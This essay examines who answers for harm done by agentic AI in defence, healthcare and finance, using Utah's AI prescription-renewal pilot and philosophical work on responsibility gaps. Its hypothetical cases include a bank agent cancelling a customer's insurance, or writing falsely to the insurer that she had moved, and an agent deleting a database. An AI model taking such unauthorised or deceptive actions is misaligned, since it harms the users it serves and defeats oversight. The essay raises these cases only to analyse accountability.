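# Human accountability for decisions made by agentic AI systems in defence, healthcare and finance

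## What AI agents do and what it means to answer for them

An AI agent is software that receives a goal, plans steps towards it and carries them out with tools, without a person approving every step. It can renew a prescription, move money between accounts or put together options for a military strike. When an agent causes harm, someone has to explain what happened and take the consequences. Officials in defence, health and finance hold that this must be a person or an institution, not the software.

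The principle of answering for the actions of others is older than computers. Commanders answer for their troops, and hospitals for their staff. AI agents make the principle harder to apply because they remove some of the points at which a person used to review a case and decide. How much harder depends on what the software does between a human instruction and its effect, and on what answering for that effect involves.

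### How an agent works

Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program trained on text to produce text in response to its input. By itself, the model answers once and stops. Developers turn it into an agent by adding ordinary software that runs it in a loop. The software gives the model a goal and a list of tools, such as a database or a payment system. The model writes a plan and names the first tool it needs. The software runs that tool and returns the result to the model, which compares it with the goal and picks the next step. The loop continues until the model reports that it has finished, the run hits a limit, or a rule sends the case to a person.

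A system that only recommends can be much simpler than an agent. A program that scores a scan for signs of cancer returns a number and stops, and nothing happens to the patient until a doctor acts on it. With an agent, a person sets the goal and the boundaries but does not direct each step, according to a working group of government officials in the OECD's *Governing with agentic AI* (2026).

*A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted a system as an agent if it had any one of four features: steps whose results shape later steps, calls to outside tools, memory kept between steps, or several modules that divide the work. A language model that answers one medical question has none of these and did not qualify. But a system could have all four, work for an hour, and still only give a doctor a suggestion. It therefore helps to ask separately how much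 the software does before anyone sees a result, and whether that result changes anything before a person acts on it.

### Three agents, and the last human act before the effect

In a hypothetical case from defence, a commander's staff asks an agent for ways to disable a radar site before dawn. The agent searches drone imagery and intelligence files, checks the surroundings against a list of protected buildings, matches the target with available weapons and ranks three options. The last human act before the strike is the commander's order, which comes after all of the agent's work. The commander sees the three options but probably not the ones the agent discarded.

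In the financial case, also invented, nobody by contrast approves the agent's specific action. A customer tells a bank's agent to keep enough in her current account for the bills and to move the rest wherever it earns the most interest. Two weeks later, at two in the morning, the agent reads the upcoming bills, compares interest rates and transfers £3,000. The customer last acted when she gave the instruction, and the bank's staff last acted when they set a transfer limit, perhaps months earlier.

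Since January 2026, people in Utah have been able to renew prescriptions through an AI agent run by a company called Doctronic, under a state programme that lets officials waive laws for promising AI products (AP, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*, 2026). The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) lists the steps. The agent verifies the patient's identity and reads a photograph of the old label or bottle. It checks a pharmacy database for any newer prescription, asks the patient about side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent tests, and compares the answers with clinical guidelines. If the case fits, the renewal goes to the patient's pharmacy; otherwise the case goes to a physician. The agent may not start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

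Here the last human act changes as the pilot advances. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, the physician reviews it afterwards. After that, physicians review 5 to 10 per cent of renewals each month. If they sample at random, a mistaken renewal has at most a 10 per cent chance of being reviewed, and by then the patient may have taken the tablets. In the later phases, the pharmacist is the last professional who can catch the mistake in time, because the pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can refer it to a Doctronic physician.

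The pilot has moved more slowly than its first headlines suggested. In January, *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) described renewals without physician involvement. In October, *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (Origo, 2026), a Hungarian news report, described a physician still approving every renewal. A difference in counting may explain some of this, since Becker's describes 250 reviews for each class of medicine, while the agreement specifies 250 patients in all. The AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to company data in *Who renews your prescription?* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026), a blog post that relays reporting by the Utah broadcaster KUER.

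The physicians' approval made a difference while it lasted. In the programme figures Origo gives, the agent proposed renewal in 72 per cent of cases, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91 per cent of those proposals. Without their review, roughly one proposal in eleven would have gone to a pharmacy against a physician's judgement. Doctronic publicly claims 97 per cent agreement. Both agreement figures come from people inside the programme, and they may count different things.

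### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers and officials describe these arrangements by the person's role in them. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves, as in both the commander's case and Utah's first phase. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, as when a bank employee follows outgoing transfers on a screen and can freeze one. With a human out of the loop, nobody approves the action or watches in time to prevent it.

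In Utah's second phase, a physician reads every renewal after it has been sent. The physician can phone the patient and correct a mistake but cannot stop the renewal, so this does not count as having a human on the loop.

Other Utah pilots also reduce physician review in stages. Nolla Health's agent prescribes acne creams. According to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026), a physician checks prescriptions beforehand for the first 100 patients, checks them afterwards each week for the next 400, and then spot-checks at least a tenth each month. For a renewal agent from a company called Legion, the Utah Department of Commerce ties each stage to how often physicians agree with the agent. They must agree in more than 98 per cent of the first 250 cases and more than 99 per cent of the next 1,000, which allows at most four disagreements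 and then nine. People chose those thresholds and decide whether the agent has met them, and they can answer for those decisions long after physicians have stopped reading individual cases.

None of these labels describes how well the person does the job. A physician who approves a renewal in two seconds is still in the loop but may not have meaningful human control. Such control requires that the system respond to the relevant human reasons and that at least one person understand it and accept responsibility for it.

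### Accountability as a relation

In everyday political talk, "accountability" often means little more than good conduct. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, compared this use of the word to "a dustbin filled with good intentions" in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) and proposed a narrower definition. He treats accountability as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, a parliament, an auditor or a superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

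Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences, and some think reporting, justification and debate are enough. Bovens holds that this possibility, even if nobody imposes any consequences, distinguishes being held to account from providing information. He defines consequences broadly, to include fines, vetoes, resignations and ruined reputations. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman can usually only make recommendations and leaves it to parliament to apply pressure.

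On paper, Doctronic's contract meets this definition. The company is the actor and the state's AI office is the forum. Each month the company must report how many renewals the agent accepted and refused, how often physicians agreed, and any complaint or adverse outcome it knows of. If the company falls short of its obligations, the office can demand fuller reports and a plan to fix the problem. If the office finds the plan inadequate, the agreement lapses and the state's licensing division can pursue its normal remedies. The company also promises, under the heading "Transparency and Accountability", to log every decision point in the system. On Bovens's account, the log alone provides only transparency, because accountability also requires a forum that reads the log, asks about it and can act on the answer.

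The office depends heavily on what the company reports. Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, told AP that Utah was mostly taking the company's word. However, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months after launch, does mention a third-party test, which found potential weaknesses under hostile use.

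The state's medical licensing board is a harder case. Its chair, Alan Smith, told AP that he and his colleagues learned of the pilot from the news. In April 2026 the board sent a letter recommending that the state suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of its 14 members signed, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The board passed judgement but could not stop the pilot, which continued. Yet the state later dropped two drugs from the list, HealthDay reports, and Nolla met the board before its own launch and accepted a physician the board chose to oversee the reviews. If the letter prompted those changes, the board had about as much force as an ombudsman, which Bovens would count.

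### Responsibility, liability, authority and oversight

A person is morally responsible for something when it is fitting to blame or praise them for it. Suppose a new head of payments joins the bank in March, and in April a regulator summons her over transfers that the agent made in February. She has to explain them on the bank's behalf, and the regulator may order changes to her department, but nobody can sensibly blame her for transfers made before she arrived. An engineer who noticed the fault in February, kept quiet and has since left does deserve blame, but there may be no forum that can summon him. A missing forum is therefore a different problem from a responsibility gap, in which someone ought to be responsible for a harm but no one meets the conditions for responsibility.

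Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or to suffer a penalty, and it can exist without personal fault. If the agent sends the £3,000 to the wrong account because of a defect that no reasonable test would have caught, the law or the contract may require the bank to refund the customer even though no employee was at fault. If the bank pays and does nothing more, it has met its liability without accounting to anyone for the error.

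The Utah agreement separates the two in a less obvious way. A clinician may be the named prescriber on renewals that the agent authorised. If the clinician only lends their name and has no direct contact with the patient or another provider, the licensing division agrees not to enforce several rules on unlawful and unprofessional conduct. The agreement does not change an injured patient's legal remedies. The clinician is therefore no longer accountable to the division for those renewals, but the company can still be sued. Becker's Hospital Review notes that Doctronic has also bought malpractice insurance for the AI system, which can compensate a patient but does not oblige anyone to explain the renewal.

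Authority is the power to decide, and the named prescriber does not exercise it in these cases. A staff officer who has to tell an inquiry how he briefed the targeting agent is accountable for his part, though he never had the power to order the strike. A commander whose superiors never look into strikes has that power but gives no account of how it is used.

Finally, oversight means watching a system and correcting it. For Bovens, accountability comes afterwards, when the actor explains their conduct. The bank employee at the screen oversees the transfer as it happens. The manager who set the transfer limit is asleep at the time and so does not oversee the transfer, but may well have to justify the limit to a regulator.

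### Oversight of a process

Much of what researchers know about supervising AI comes from systems that produce one output for a person to accept or reject. In *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration*, Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026) argue that some of this knowledge does not apply to agents. They sort public-sector systems into five classes: handwritten rules, learned rules that experts can inspect, learned rules that they cannot, general-purpose models such as chatbots, and agents. An official can read a chatbot's answer before relying on it, but an agent acts over time and across several systems without review at each step. Oversight therefore has to move from checking finished outputs to monitoring a running process and interrupting it.

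If the bank's agent misreads a bill at the second step, every later step may be correct given that mistake, and a reviewer who sees only the final transfer will find an ordinary-looking payment within the limit. Such errors are more likely in longer tasks. If an agent gets each step right 99 times in 100 and its errors are independent of one another, it will finish a twenty-step task without error only about 82 times in 100.

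The argument rests on how such systems work, and little observation supports it so far. Rystrøm and colleagues examined 91 widely cited papers on AI in government from 2019 to 2025 and found no study of an agent among them. In 55 per cent of the papers they could not tell for certain what type of system the researchers had studied, and 41 per cent drew at least one conclusion broader than their evidence supported. They acknowledge that their method partly explains the absence of agents, because choosing papers by citations favours older ones and language-model agents only began to appear in 2023. The absence is also specific to public administration. Xu and colleagues found 223 studies of agents in healthcare alone, but most of that research used benchmarks and controlled tests, where no patient, regulator or court needed an explanation.

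Findings about systems that only recommend are therefore safest to apply when an agent stops and waits for a person, as the commander's agent does. Even then, they cover the final decision but little of the searching and discarding that came before it. They are much less useful for the bank's agent, which does not stop.

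## Why officials say accountability cannot pass to a machine

India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, told the Global Fintech Fest, an industry conference in Mumbai, on 11 September 2026 that agentic AI can go beyond recommendations and take direct action. "AI may assist judgment, but responsibility must remain human and institutional," she said, according to Mint (2026). She also wanted higher-stakes decisions to get more "review, explanation and appeal", as quoted in Financial Express' *Need stronger guardrails against Agentic AI risks* (2026). Mint printed "opinion" instead of "appeal", a difference that matters because an appeal gives customers a way to challenge a decision.

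At the same conference two days earlier, Deputy Governor Jain of India's central bank had applied the principle to firms that buy their AI from someone else. Jain said in *Emerging Technologies in Finance* (2026) that an institution may outsource the computation but "cannot outsource the consequence".

Lt Gen Vipul Shinghal, a deputy chief of India's army staff, said at the Synergia Conclave in New Delhi on 11 March 2026 that an AI system cannot give a commander a "moral buffer", because lives are at stake and the commander is still morally responsible. The New Indian Express reports that he was discussing software that recommends strikes within seconds, and that he imagined a commander who pauses to ask what the system does not know. Mint reports that General NS Raja Subramani, India's Chief of Defence Staff, told a Defence Tech Summit in October 2026 that the final decision must stay with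 the commander, though this is strictly a point about authority rather than accountability.

In 2019 the states that belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms, affirmed a set of guiding principles on autonomous weapons. Under one of these, reprinted by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, humans must retain responsibility for decisions to use weapons because accountability cannot pass to machines. The UK repeated the point in a 2023 statement and added that using an autonomous weapon does not remove an individual's responsibility under international humanitarian law, the law that governs conduct in war.

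Officials agree on the principle but not on how to apply it. A SIPRI report (2022) calls human responsibility for autonomous weapons undisputed, but notes that diplomats had paid little attention to how to hold a person responsible in practice. In November 2026 the CCW states gave themselves two years to develop an instrument on them and left open whether it would be legally binding (News, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

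Clinicians remain legally and ethically accountable for decisions they make with AI tools that they may only partly understand, according to *Artificial intelligence is reshaping health systems*, UNRIC's summary of a report on the European Union by the World Health Organization's European office. The World Health Professions Alliance, which represents professional bodies rather than governments, went further in a statement for the World Health Assembly in May. WHPA (2026) wants regulation to ensure that licensed professionals keep final clinical authority.

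The two Indian officers and WHO/Europe all described a person who reads a recommendation and then decides. Their statements fit the targeting agent that stops for the commander's order, but they fit the later phases of Utah's prescription pilot poorly. No clinician decides on a renewal in those phases before it goes out, and it is unclear which clinician WHO/Europe would hold responsible. The alliance's view probably implies that the state should not allow those phases at all.

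Officials rarely explain why accountability cannot pass to a machine. Their remarks suggest three arguments, and "cannot" means something different in each. The first is that a machine is unable to answer for anything. The second is that excusing the people behind the machine would make them careless. The third is that the law does not let those people pass on their duty.

### Whether a machine could answer for itself

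The guiding principle of 2019 rests on an argument about what machines are able to do:

1. To be accountable, an actor must be able to explain its conduct, face judgement and bear consequences.
2. A machine cannot do all of these things.
3. So accountability cannot pass to a machine.

Machines come closer to meeting the requirement for explanation than any other. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 5, No. 3*, the South Korean engineer David Shim argued at an earlier CCW meeting that the key benefit of a human operator is that others can ask why the operator made a decision. He suggested programming something similar into weapons. Today's agents can produce a reason on request, but a language model may give a fluent reason that had no part in its choice. An investigator would therefore still need the logs and someone able to interpret them.

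The difficulty of imposing consequences on a machine is a bigger obstacle. An engineer can delete the bank's agent after a mistaken transfer, which may protect other customers. But as far as anyone can tell, the agent has no stake in continuing to exist, and deleting it does not by itself penalise the people who set it up.

Companies can be held accountable even though they are not human beings. A regulator can question a bank, fine it and withdraw its licence. In a February 2017 resolution on civil law rules for robotics, the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider a similar status for machines. The most sophisticated autonomous robots would be "electronic persons", responsible for making good any damage they cause. The Commission never proposed such a law, and in October 2020 the Parliament concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

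A legislature could still create electronic persons, but holding them accountable would be difficult. A fine works on a bank because it affects the people in it. Shareholders lose money, directors have to explain themselves and managers may lose their jobs, so those who run the bank have a reason to run it differently. If an electronic person had people like this behind it, they would be the ones who answered, and it would be much like an ordinary company. Without them, the fine would only take money that no one minded losing. A developer might train an agent to protect its account balance, so that it changed its behaviour after a fine. The fine would then be a way of adjusting the software, and somebody would still have to answer for choosing to control it that way.

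Giving an AI agent its own money or insurance can settle liability for a loss, but not accountability for it. Suppose the law treats a bank's agent as a separate legal person with £10,000, and it sends £100,000 of customers' money to the wrong accounts. The customers would recover only a tenth of their loss, and the bank would owe them nothing. Sufficient insurance would cover the rest, but the agent would not have to be a legal person for that, just as a car does not have to be one for motor insurance.

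The argument therefore holds for current systems, but it proves less than officials need. It shows that the machine is not accountable, but leaves open the possibility that nobody is. Speaking for Human Rights Watch, Docherty (2016) drew nearly the opposite lesson in *Statement on International Humanitarian Law, CCW meeting on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. She held that an individual should answer for violations of international law, and warned that weapons with no human in the loop could create an accountability gap. *Institutionalizing proxy responsibility*, a paper about decisions to go to war, also starts from the premise that AI systems are not moral agents. It proposes oversight bodies through which some other actor would take responsibility for what the AI decides. On that view, someone has to arrange for people to be responsible when a machine takes over a decision, because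 responsibility does not simply "remain" with them.

### Whether people would take care if others paid

Sitharaman's own argument was about risk. Unless safeguards arrive quickly, she said, society at large has to deal with AI going rogue, and she called this "an unsustainable distribution of risk". In full, the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Those who choose whether and how to deploy an agent largely determine how much care goes into it.
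2. They will take less care if the cost of its mistakes falls on other people.
3. Less care means more harm that they could have prevented.
4. So they should bear the consequences themselves.

A higher transfer limit at the bank, for example, lets the agent move more money to better accounts, which may attract customers, but it also makes each error more expensive. If the customers bear the losses, the bank has a strong reason to raise the limit and little reason to pay for testing.

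This claim about how people behave could fail in particular cases. A firm that fears for its reputation may take care even when the law does not hold it liable. A small firm may gamble because it would go bankrupt before paying for a very large loss. A fully insured bank may take less care, but an insurer that charges higher premiums for badly tested agents would give the bank a reason to test them. Insurers need records of past losses to set those premiums, and agents are too new to have many. The argument requires only that some of the cost depend on how much care people take, not that the deployer pay for everything itself.

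The more serious difficulty is that several parties influence how much care goes into an agent. The bank can test the agent, set its limits and decline to buy it, but only the provider can retrain the underlying model. Jain holds that responsibility for managing risk does not disappear because a third party supplied the technology. On this argument he is right, since the bank's choices still affect how much care is taken, but the provider is also responsible for its own choices for the same reason.

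The argument is much weaker for holding a clinician responsible for a tool that the hospital chose. Hans Kluge, WHO's regional director for Europe, warned in Lisbon in July that a health worker who has learned to trust a system they cannot question may make mistakes outside their control (Kluge, *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible*, 2026). If the hospital bought the tool and told doctors to use it, punishing a doctor gives the hospital little reason to buy a better tool. The doctor can only recheck everything or ignore the tool. *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (WHO/Europe, 2025) reports that only 8 per cent of 50 countries surveyed, or about four, had liability standards for AI in health. A WHO/Europe adviser said that without clear standards, clinicians may be reluctant to rely on AI and patients may have no clear path to redress.

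Shinghal described a similar dilemma in the army. A commander who ignores the system's recommendation may lose the opportunity and have to explain why, while one who follows it may kill the wrong people. If commanders are much more likely to face an inquiry for missing an opportunity than for killing the wrong people, making them answerable could push them towards firing. Their superiors shape this incentive by deciding which mistakes to investigate.

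### Whether the law lets the duty go

The UK's statement points to an argument from law, which does not depend on predicting how anyone will behave:

1. The law gives the power to use force, to treat patients or to refuse credit to particular people and bodies.
2. With the power comes a duty to answer for how they use it.
3. The holder of the power may hand over tasks but not that duty.
4. So the duty stays with the holder when an agent carries out the task.

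Article 36 (2019), a group that campaigns on weapons, thought this so obvious that states could arguably take it for granted. It criticised some of its allies for saying that autonomous weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks likely to cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military gain. Because that rule binds people, complaining that a weapon cannot follow it implies that the obligation has already moved to the weapon. Another speaker at the meeting where Shim appeared went further, arguing that only a change in the law could create an accountability gap, because existing law already holds people to account when they misuse equipment or choose badly.

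But laws change, and some now bar a defendant from blaming the AI. Utah, by contrast, relaxed its conduct rules for the named prescriber, though the officials who agreed to this can still be held accountable for that decision. So in the legal argument, "cannot" means "may not, unless a lawmaker or regulator decides otherwise".

Duties of this kind can pass from one person to another. When a family doctor properly refers a patient to a surgeon, the surgeon, not the doctor, answers for the stitches. But the doctor cannot hand the patient to something that no licensing board can question or discipline. The legal argument therefore relies on the claim about machines, because the duty can pass only to someone able to bear it, and current AI agents are not able to.

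The argument is also stronger for some powers than for others. Soldiers may kill in war only because the law grants them an exceptional permission, so it is natural to insist that whoever has that permission also accounts for its use. A doctor's licence is a similar but less extreme permission. A private lender, however, needs no special permission to refuse credit, and any duty to explain the refusal comes from rules that protect customers. Jain relied on customer protection when he said that the obligation to treat customers fairly does not change when an algorithm influences the decision.

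### Schwarz's criticism of "responsible AI"

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, thinks the military version of this debate has lost sight of what responsibility is. In *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (2026), she observes that despite a large literature on the responsibility gap, most of the practical effort goes into making systems "responsible by design" or fitting legal requirements into each stage of development. She calls this work important but objects that it reduces ethics to compliance with the law, when not everything lawful is ethical. She also objects to politicians using "responsibility" as a signifier, a word that carries weight without anyone having to explain it.

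Her alternative starts from the Latin roots of "responsibility", which suggest pledging something in return. Being responsible means answering to the people an action affects and regarding them as human beings rather than data points. She would rather ask whether current choices are leading to a more violent future than ask what would make a weapon legally compliant. *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* (2026) makes a narrower version of this complaint. It separates following rules from exercising judgement, and warns against confusing traceability with accountability, because a perfect record of who pressed which button does not show whether that person judged well.

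Shinghal and Subramani said who must decide or feel responsible, but in the reported remarks neither said whom the commander answers to. Schwarz is right about this omission. In practice, the commander will usually answer to a superior officer or a military court, and seldom to the family of someone killed in the strike. Sitharaman's "appeal" addresses this question better, provided the bank's customer can actually bring one.

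Her criticism is less persuasive as a reason to focus less on compliance. A court can enforce a legal rule against an unwilling army, but it is hard to see how anyone would enforce an inner sense of obligation to strangers. Legal duties seem to be the minimum that her wider notion would build on. No arrangement for assigning responsibility afterwards can settle the separate question of whether states should build faster weapons at all.

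### Who the "humans and institutions" are

Sitharaman's phrase could apply to almost anyone, but Panda (2026), in *FM Sitharaman for AI safeguards to keep pace with rapid tech evolution*, reports that in her speech she specifically warned regulators, boards and senior managers against leaving AI to their technology teams. Among other officials, Jain refers to the institution, Shinghal to the commander, WHO/Europe to the clinician, and the UK to the individual under the law of war.

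If only the bank answers for its agent's transfers, shareholders pay the fine and the executive who insisted on a higher limit may keep her bonus. Holding only the head of payments accountable may mean that the directors who cut her staff never have to explain why. A rule that holds "humans and institutions" accountable without dividing responsibility between them lets each blame the other.

Jain's formula protects customers, who can complain to their bank without first tracking down a software company. AI providers might also welcome it, because it directs questions to the bank. But the argument from incentives does not excuse providers, whose choices affect every bank that uses their models. Sitharaman asked pointedly who from the global AI industry would stand up and reassure the public. *Humanity’s Promethean Gap with AI* (Csernatoni, 2026) argues that the companies developing the most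 advanced systems keep considerable power to define the risks and the terms on which others examine them. A regulator who sees only the tests that a provider chose to publish will struggle to ask about the others.

Senior officials can also use the principle to avoid blame. Saying that the commander is still morally responsible can make it easy to forget the minister who bought a system that leaves the commander a few seconds to decide. Shinghal, however, wanted the law to settle which decisions people may delegate to AI, and he said commanders need enough time, enough knowledge of the situation and the ability to override the system. Commanders in the field cannot provide these things for themselves, so by the argument from incentives, the legislators, defence ministries and army headquarters that can provide them should answer for failing to do so. Much the same applies to the health ministries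 that Kluge asked to provide liability standards and training.

One remedy is to write down in advance who is accountable for what. In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, Chateigner (2026) argues that responsibility for military AI spreads across designers, operators and policymakers, and proposes named accountability roles alongside audits and limits on deployment. He considers how such measures might have changed eight cases between 1988 and 2025, and concludes that each addresses one kind of failure but none is enough alone. Judgements about what might have happened are weak evidence, but his conclusion is modest. With named roles, investigators at least know whom to call. But a named role will not make anyone more careful if the person in it has no say over what the organisation buys, what limits it sets or how many people it employs to watch the system.

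## When no one, or the wrong person, is held responsible

Investigators can use a list of named roles to find out whom to contact, but that person may not deserve any blame. Some philosophers argue that when a machine learns or chooses for itself, there may be nobody who does. Other researchers worry more that the person closest to the machine will be wrongly blamed.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

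Andreas Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, named the problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He starts from how people ordinarily treat machines. The maker supplies a manual that specifies what the machine will do. An operator who follows it can predict the machine, and so accepts responsibility for using it. If the machine does something the manual rules out, the maker is responsible instead. Either way, responsibility goes to whoever had control. His argument is that learning machines break this arrangement:

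1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently.
2. A machine that learns while it works changes the rules by which it acts.
3. So neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control what it will do in a particular situation.
4. So neither of them is responsible for what it does there.

One of his examples is a lift in an office tower that learns the building's traffic by trial and error. It strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The maker may be able to prove that waiting times will shorten in the long run, but not what the lift will do on a given morning. The maker also cannot remove the errors, because the lift has to make some in order to learn.

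Matthias considers having an expert check each decision, but objects that people often want these machines where no expert is available, or where the machine works too fast for one to check. Society could also stop using the machines, but he thinks that is unrealistic. Both objections are weaker for the bank's agent, since a transfer could easily wait until morning for someone to approve it, and the bank leaves out that step because it costs money.

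Language-model agents also differ from Matthias's lift. The provider usually fixes the model before release, so it does not retrain itself on each customer, though the agent may keep notes between tasks. The provider can run the same version through thousands of trial tasks, which would be much less informative for a lift that keeps changing. An agent is hard to predict because it may meet many different situations and its tools give it many ways to act. His third step is still plausible for any single action, but the provider and the bank can learn a good deal from testing about the kinds of action to expect.

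### Sparrow's version for weapons

The Australian philosopher Robert Sparrow applied the argument to war. In *Killer Robots* (2007), he imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. It does so for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, and not because of a malfunction. A human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should stand trial when there is no human pilot.

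He first considers the programmers, who are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the aircraft sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army took on the risk. And if the aircraft learns from experience, it can make choices that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.

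The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility, since an officer who orders an artillery barrage is responsible for the shells that land in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this comparison for the weapons that existed when he wrote, but he thinks it fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's order then influences the attack without determining it.

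The only remaining candidate for responsibility is the aircraft itself. Sparrow thinks a responsible party must be someone or something it makes sense to punish, and he doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that would satisfy a victim's family.

In "Killer Robots", Robert Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be fully responsible themselves. He argues that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He writes that killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin. An army could declare the commanding officer responsible, but that would risk punishing the officer for something he could not control.

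Sparrow thought that requiring a human to approve each attack would avoid the problem for a while, but he expected the speed of combat to push armies into dropping the requirement. He also saw that approval may not be enough, since a fighter pilot who fires because a computer has marked an aircraft as hostile depends on the computer's judgement. The commander with three ranked targets is in much the same position. If the agent cleared a building that should have been on the protected list, the commander may have had no way of noticing the error before approving the strike.

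Sparrow's case is strongest for a machine with ends of its own, which current agents hardly have. Medsker and Virmani (2026), in *The accountability vacuum*, trace much of the confusion to the word "autonomous". Engineers use it for software that runs without a prompt at every step, while moral philosophers, following Kant, use it for a being that can choose the principles it lives by. When an agent deletes a company's database, only the first sense applies. People trained the agent, set its permissions and authorised its use, and explaining the deletion by the agent's "autonomy" draws attention away from them.

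### A permitted goal and an unexpected route

To test the replies to Matthias and Sparrow, suppose the bank's agent is again looking after the customer's bills and savings. The bank has let the agent manage regular payments so that it can shift their dates. The agent cancels her home insurance, which lets it move more money into savings, as she asked. A month later a pipe bursts, and she has no cover for £40,000 of repairs. Nobody at the bank or the provider had considered that the agent might cancel insurance.

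On Matthias's argument, nobody is responsible, because nobody could have predicted this action. The most direct reply is that responsibility requires only that someone could have foreseen the kind of harm. A bank that lets software cancel payments should realise that the software may cancel one the customer needs. English and Scottish courts reason in a similar way about negligence. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen in Edinburgh had left an open manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, and an explosion burned him badly. Nobody could have expected an explosion, but the House of Lords held that burns from a lamp were foreseeable and that this was enough.

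Matthias dismisses this sort of foresight in a footnote. He says that knowing 97 per cent of lifts perform close to their best does not guarantee that a particular lift will make no error. That is true, but people are responsible for many risks that they know only as rates. A driver who speeds past a school is responsible for the danger to children, even without knowing which child might step out. *Find the Gap* makes the broader point that people constantly act with incomplete knowledge and control. If that were enough to remove responsibility, there would be very little of it between human beings either.

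The difficulty with the reply is deciding how broadly to describe the harm. The bank could have acted on a specific risk, such as the agent cancelling something important, by withholding the permission or asking the customer to confirm. But the risk that the agent might do "something bad" is always foreseeable, and the bank could avoid it only by not using an agent. Suppose instead that the bank had blocked cancellations, tested the agent for months and limited it to writing routine messages. The agent then wrote to the insurer that the customer had moved house, and the insurer ended the policy. It is much less clear that anyone at the bank should have foreseen this.

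The bank was ignorant in both versions, but in the first it had an easy way to prevent the outcome and did not use it. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) calls the usual concept of a responsibility gap defective and proposes treating gaps in knowledge separately from misalignments of control. The first version of the case supports this separation, because an organisation that cannot predict an agent may still be able to restrict it.

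### Whether the remaining gap matters

Peter Königs, another philosopher, accepts that gaps may arise but thinks they need not worry us much. Champagne reports in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"* (2025) that, for Königs, a gap is plausible only when nobody was careless or malicious. If a manufacturer or operator was negligent, the machine's autonomy does not excuse them. On this view, there is no gap in the first version of the insurance case, because the bank gave the agent a dangerous permission without thinking, but there may be one in the second version.

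Marc Champagne objects that an unproblematic responsibility gap is a contradiction, like a calamity that bothers nobody. He argues that if it is good to be able to assign responsibility, it must be bad to be unable to. But something can be slightly bad and not worth much effort to fix, and Champagne himself says only that the gap is a problem "to some degree". He also limits the argument to machines with something like free will, whose choices have no causal link to what their makers did. Few people would claim this of the bank's agent. If Champagne is right about what creates a gap, current agents do not create one.

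A more practical worry is that people will take less care if they expect nobody to be held responsible. But if a bank escapes blame only when it has been careful, it still has a reason to be careful. The worry becomes serious if investigators cannot tell careful banks from careless ones, because every careless bank will then claim to have been careful. Königs's reassurance therefore depends on records that show what the bank tested, what it allowed and why.

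Daniel Tigard goes further than Königs and denies that there is a responsibility gap. John Danaher summarises Tigard's argument in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*. Either someone can trace the harm back to a responsible person, so there is no gap, or nobody is a fitting object of blame, so it is a mistake to demand that someone be responsible, as it would be after a lightning strike.

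This argument works quite well against the wish to blame someone when a careful bank has had bad luck. It works less well against Sparrow, who asks armies to decide before any harm occurs not to use weapons that will typically leave nobody responsible for the people they kill. Nobody has a similar choice about deaths from lightning. Whether Tigard can dismiss Sparrow's demand depends on whether the dead and their families are owed a person who is responsible, which his dilemma does not settle.

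### Answering without fault

Maximilian Kiener, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, thinks the problem is a surplus of responsibility, not the shortage that philosophers have been looking for. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), he proposes "strict moral answerability", under which people are answerable for a harm, even if they were not at fault, if they caused it and had an obligation to guard against harm of that type.

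His main example comes from the philosopher Bernard Williams. A lorry driver who is taking every care runs over a child. Nobody should blame him, but it would be appalling if he shrugged and said that the death had nothing to do with him. The parents may ask him what happened and what precautions he took, and he owes them a reply. A short one could be enough, such as "I did my best, but I failed, and that failure was beyond my control."

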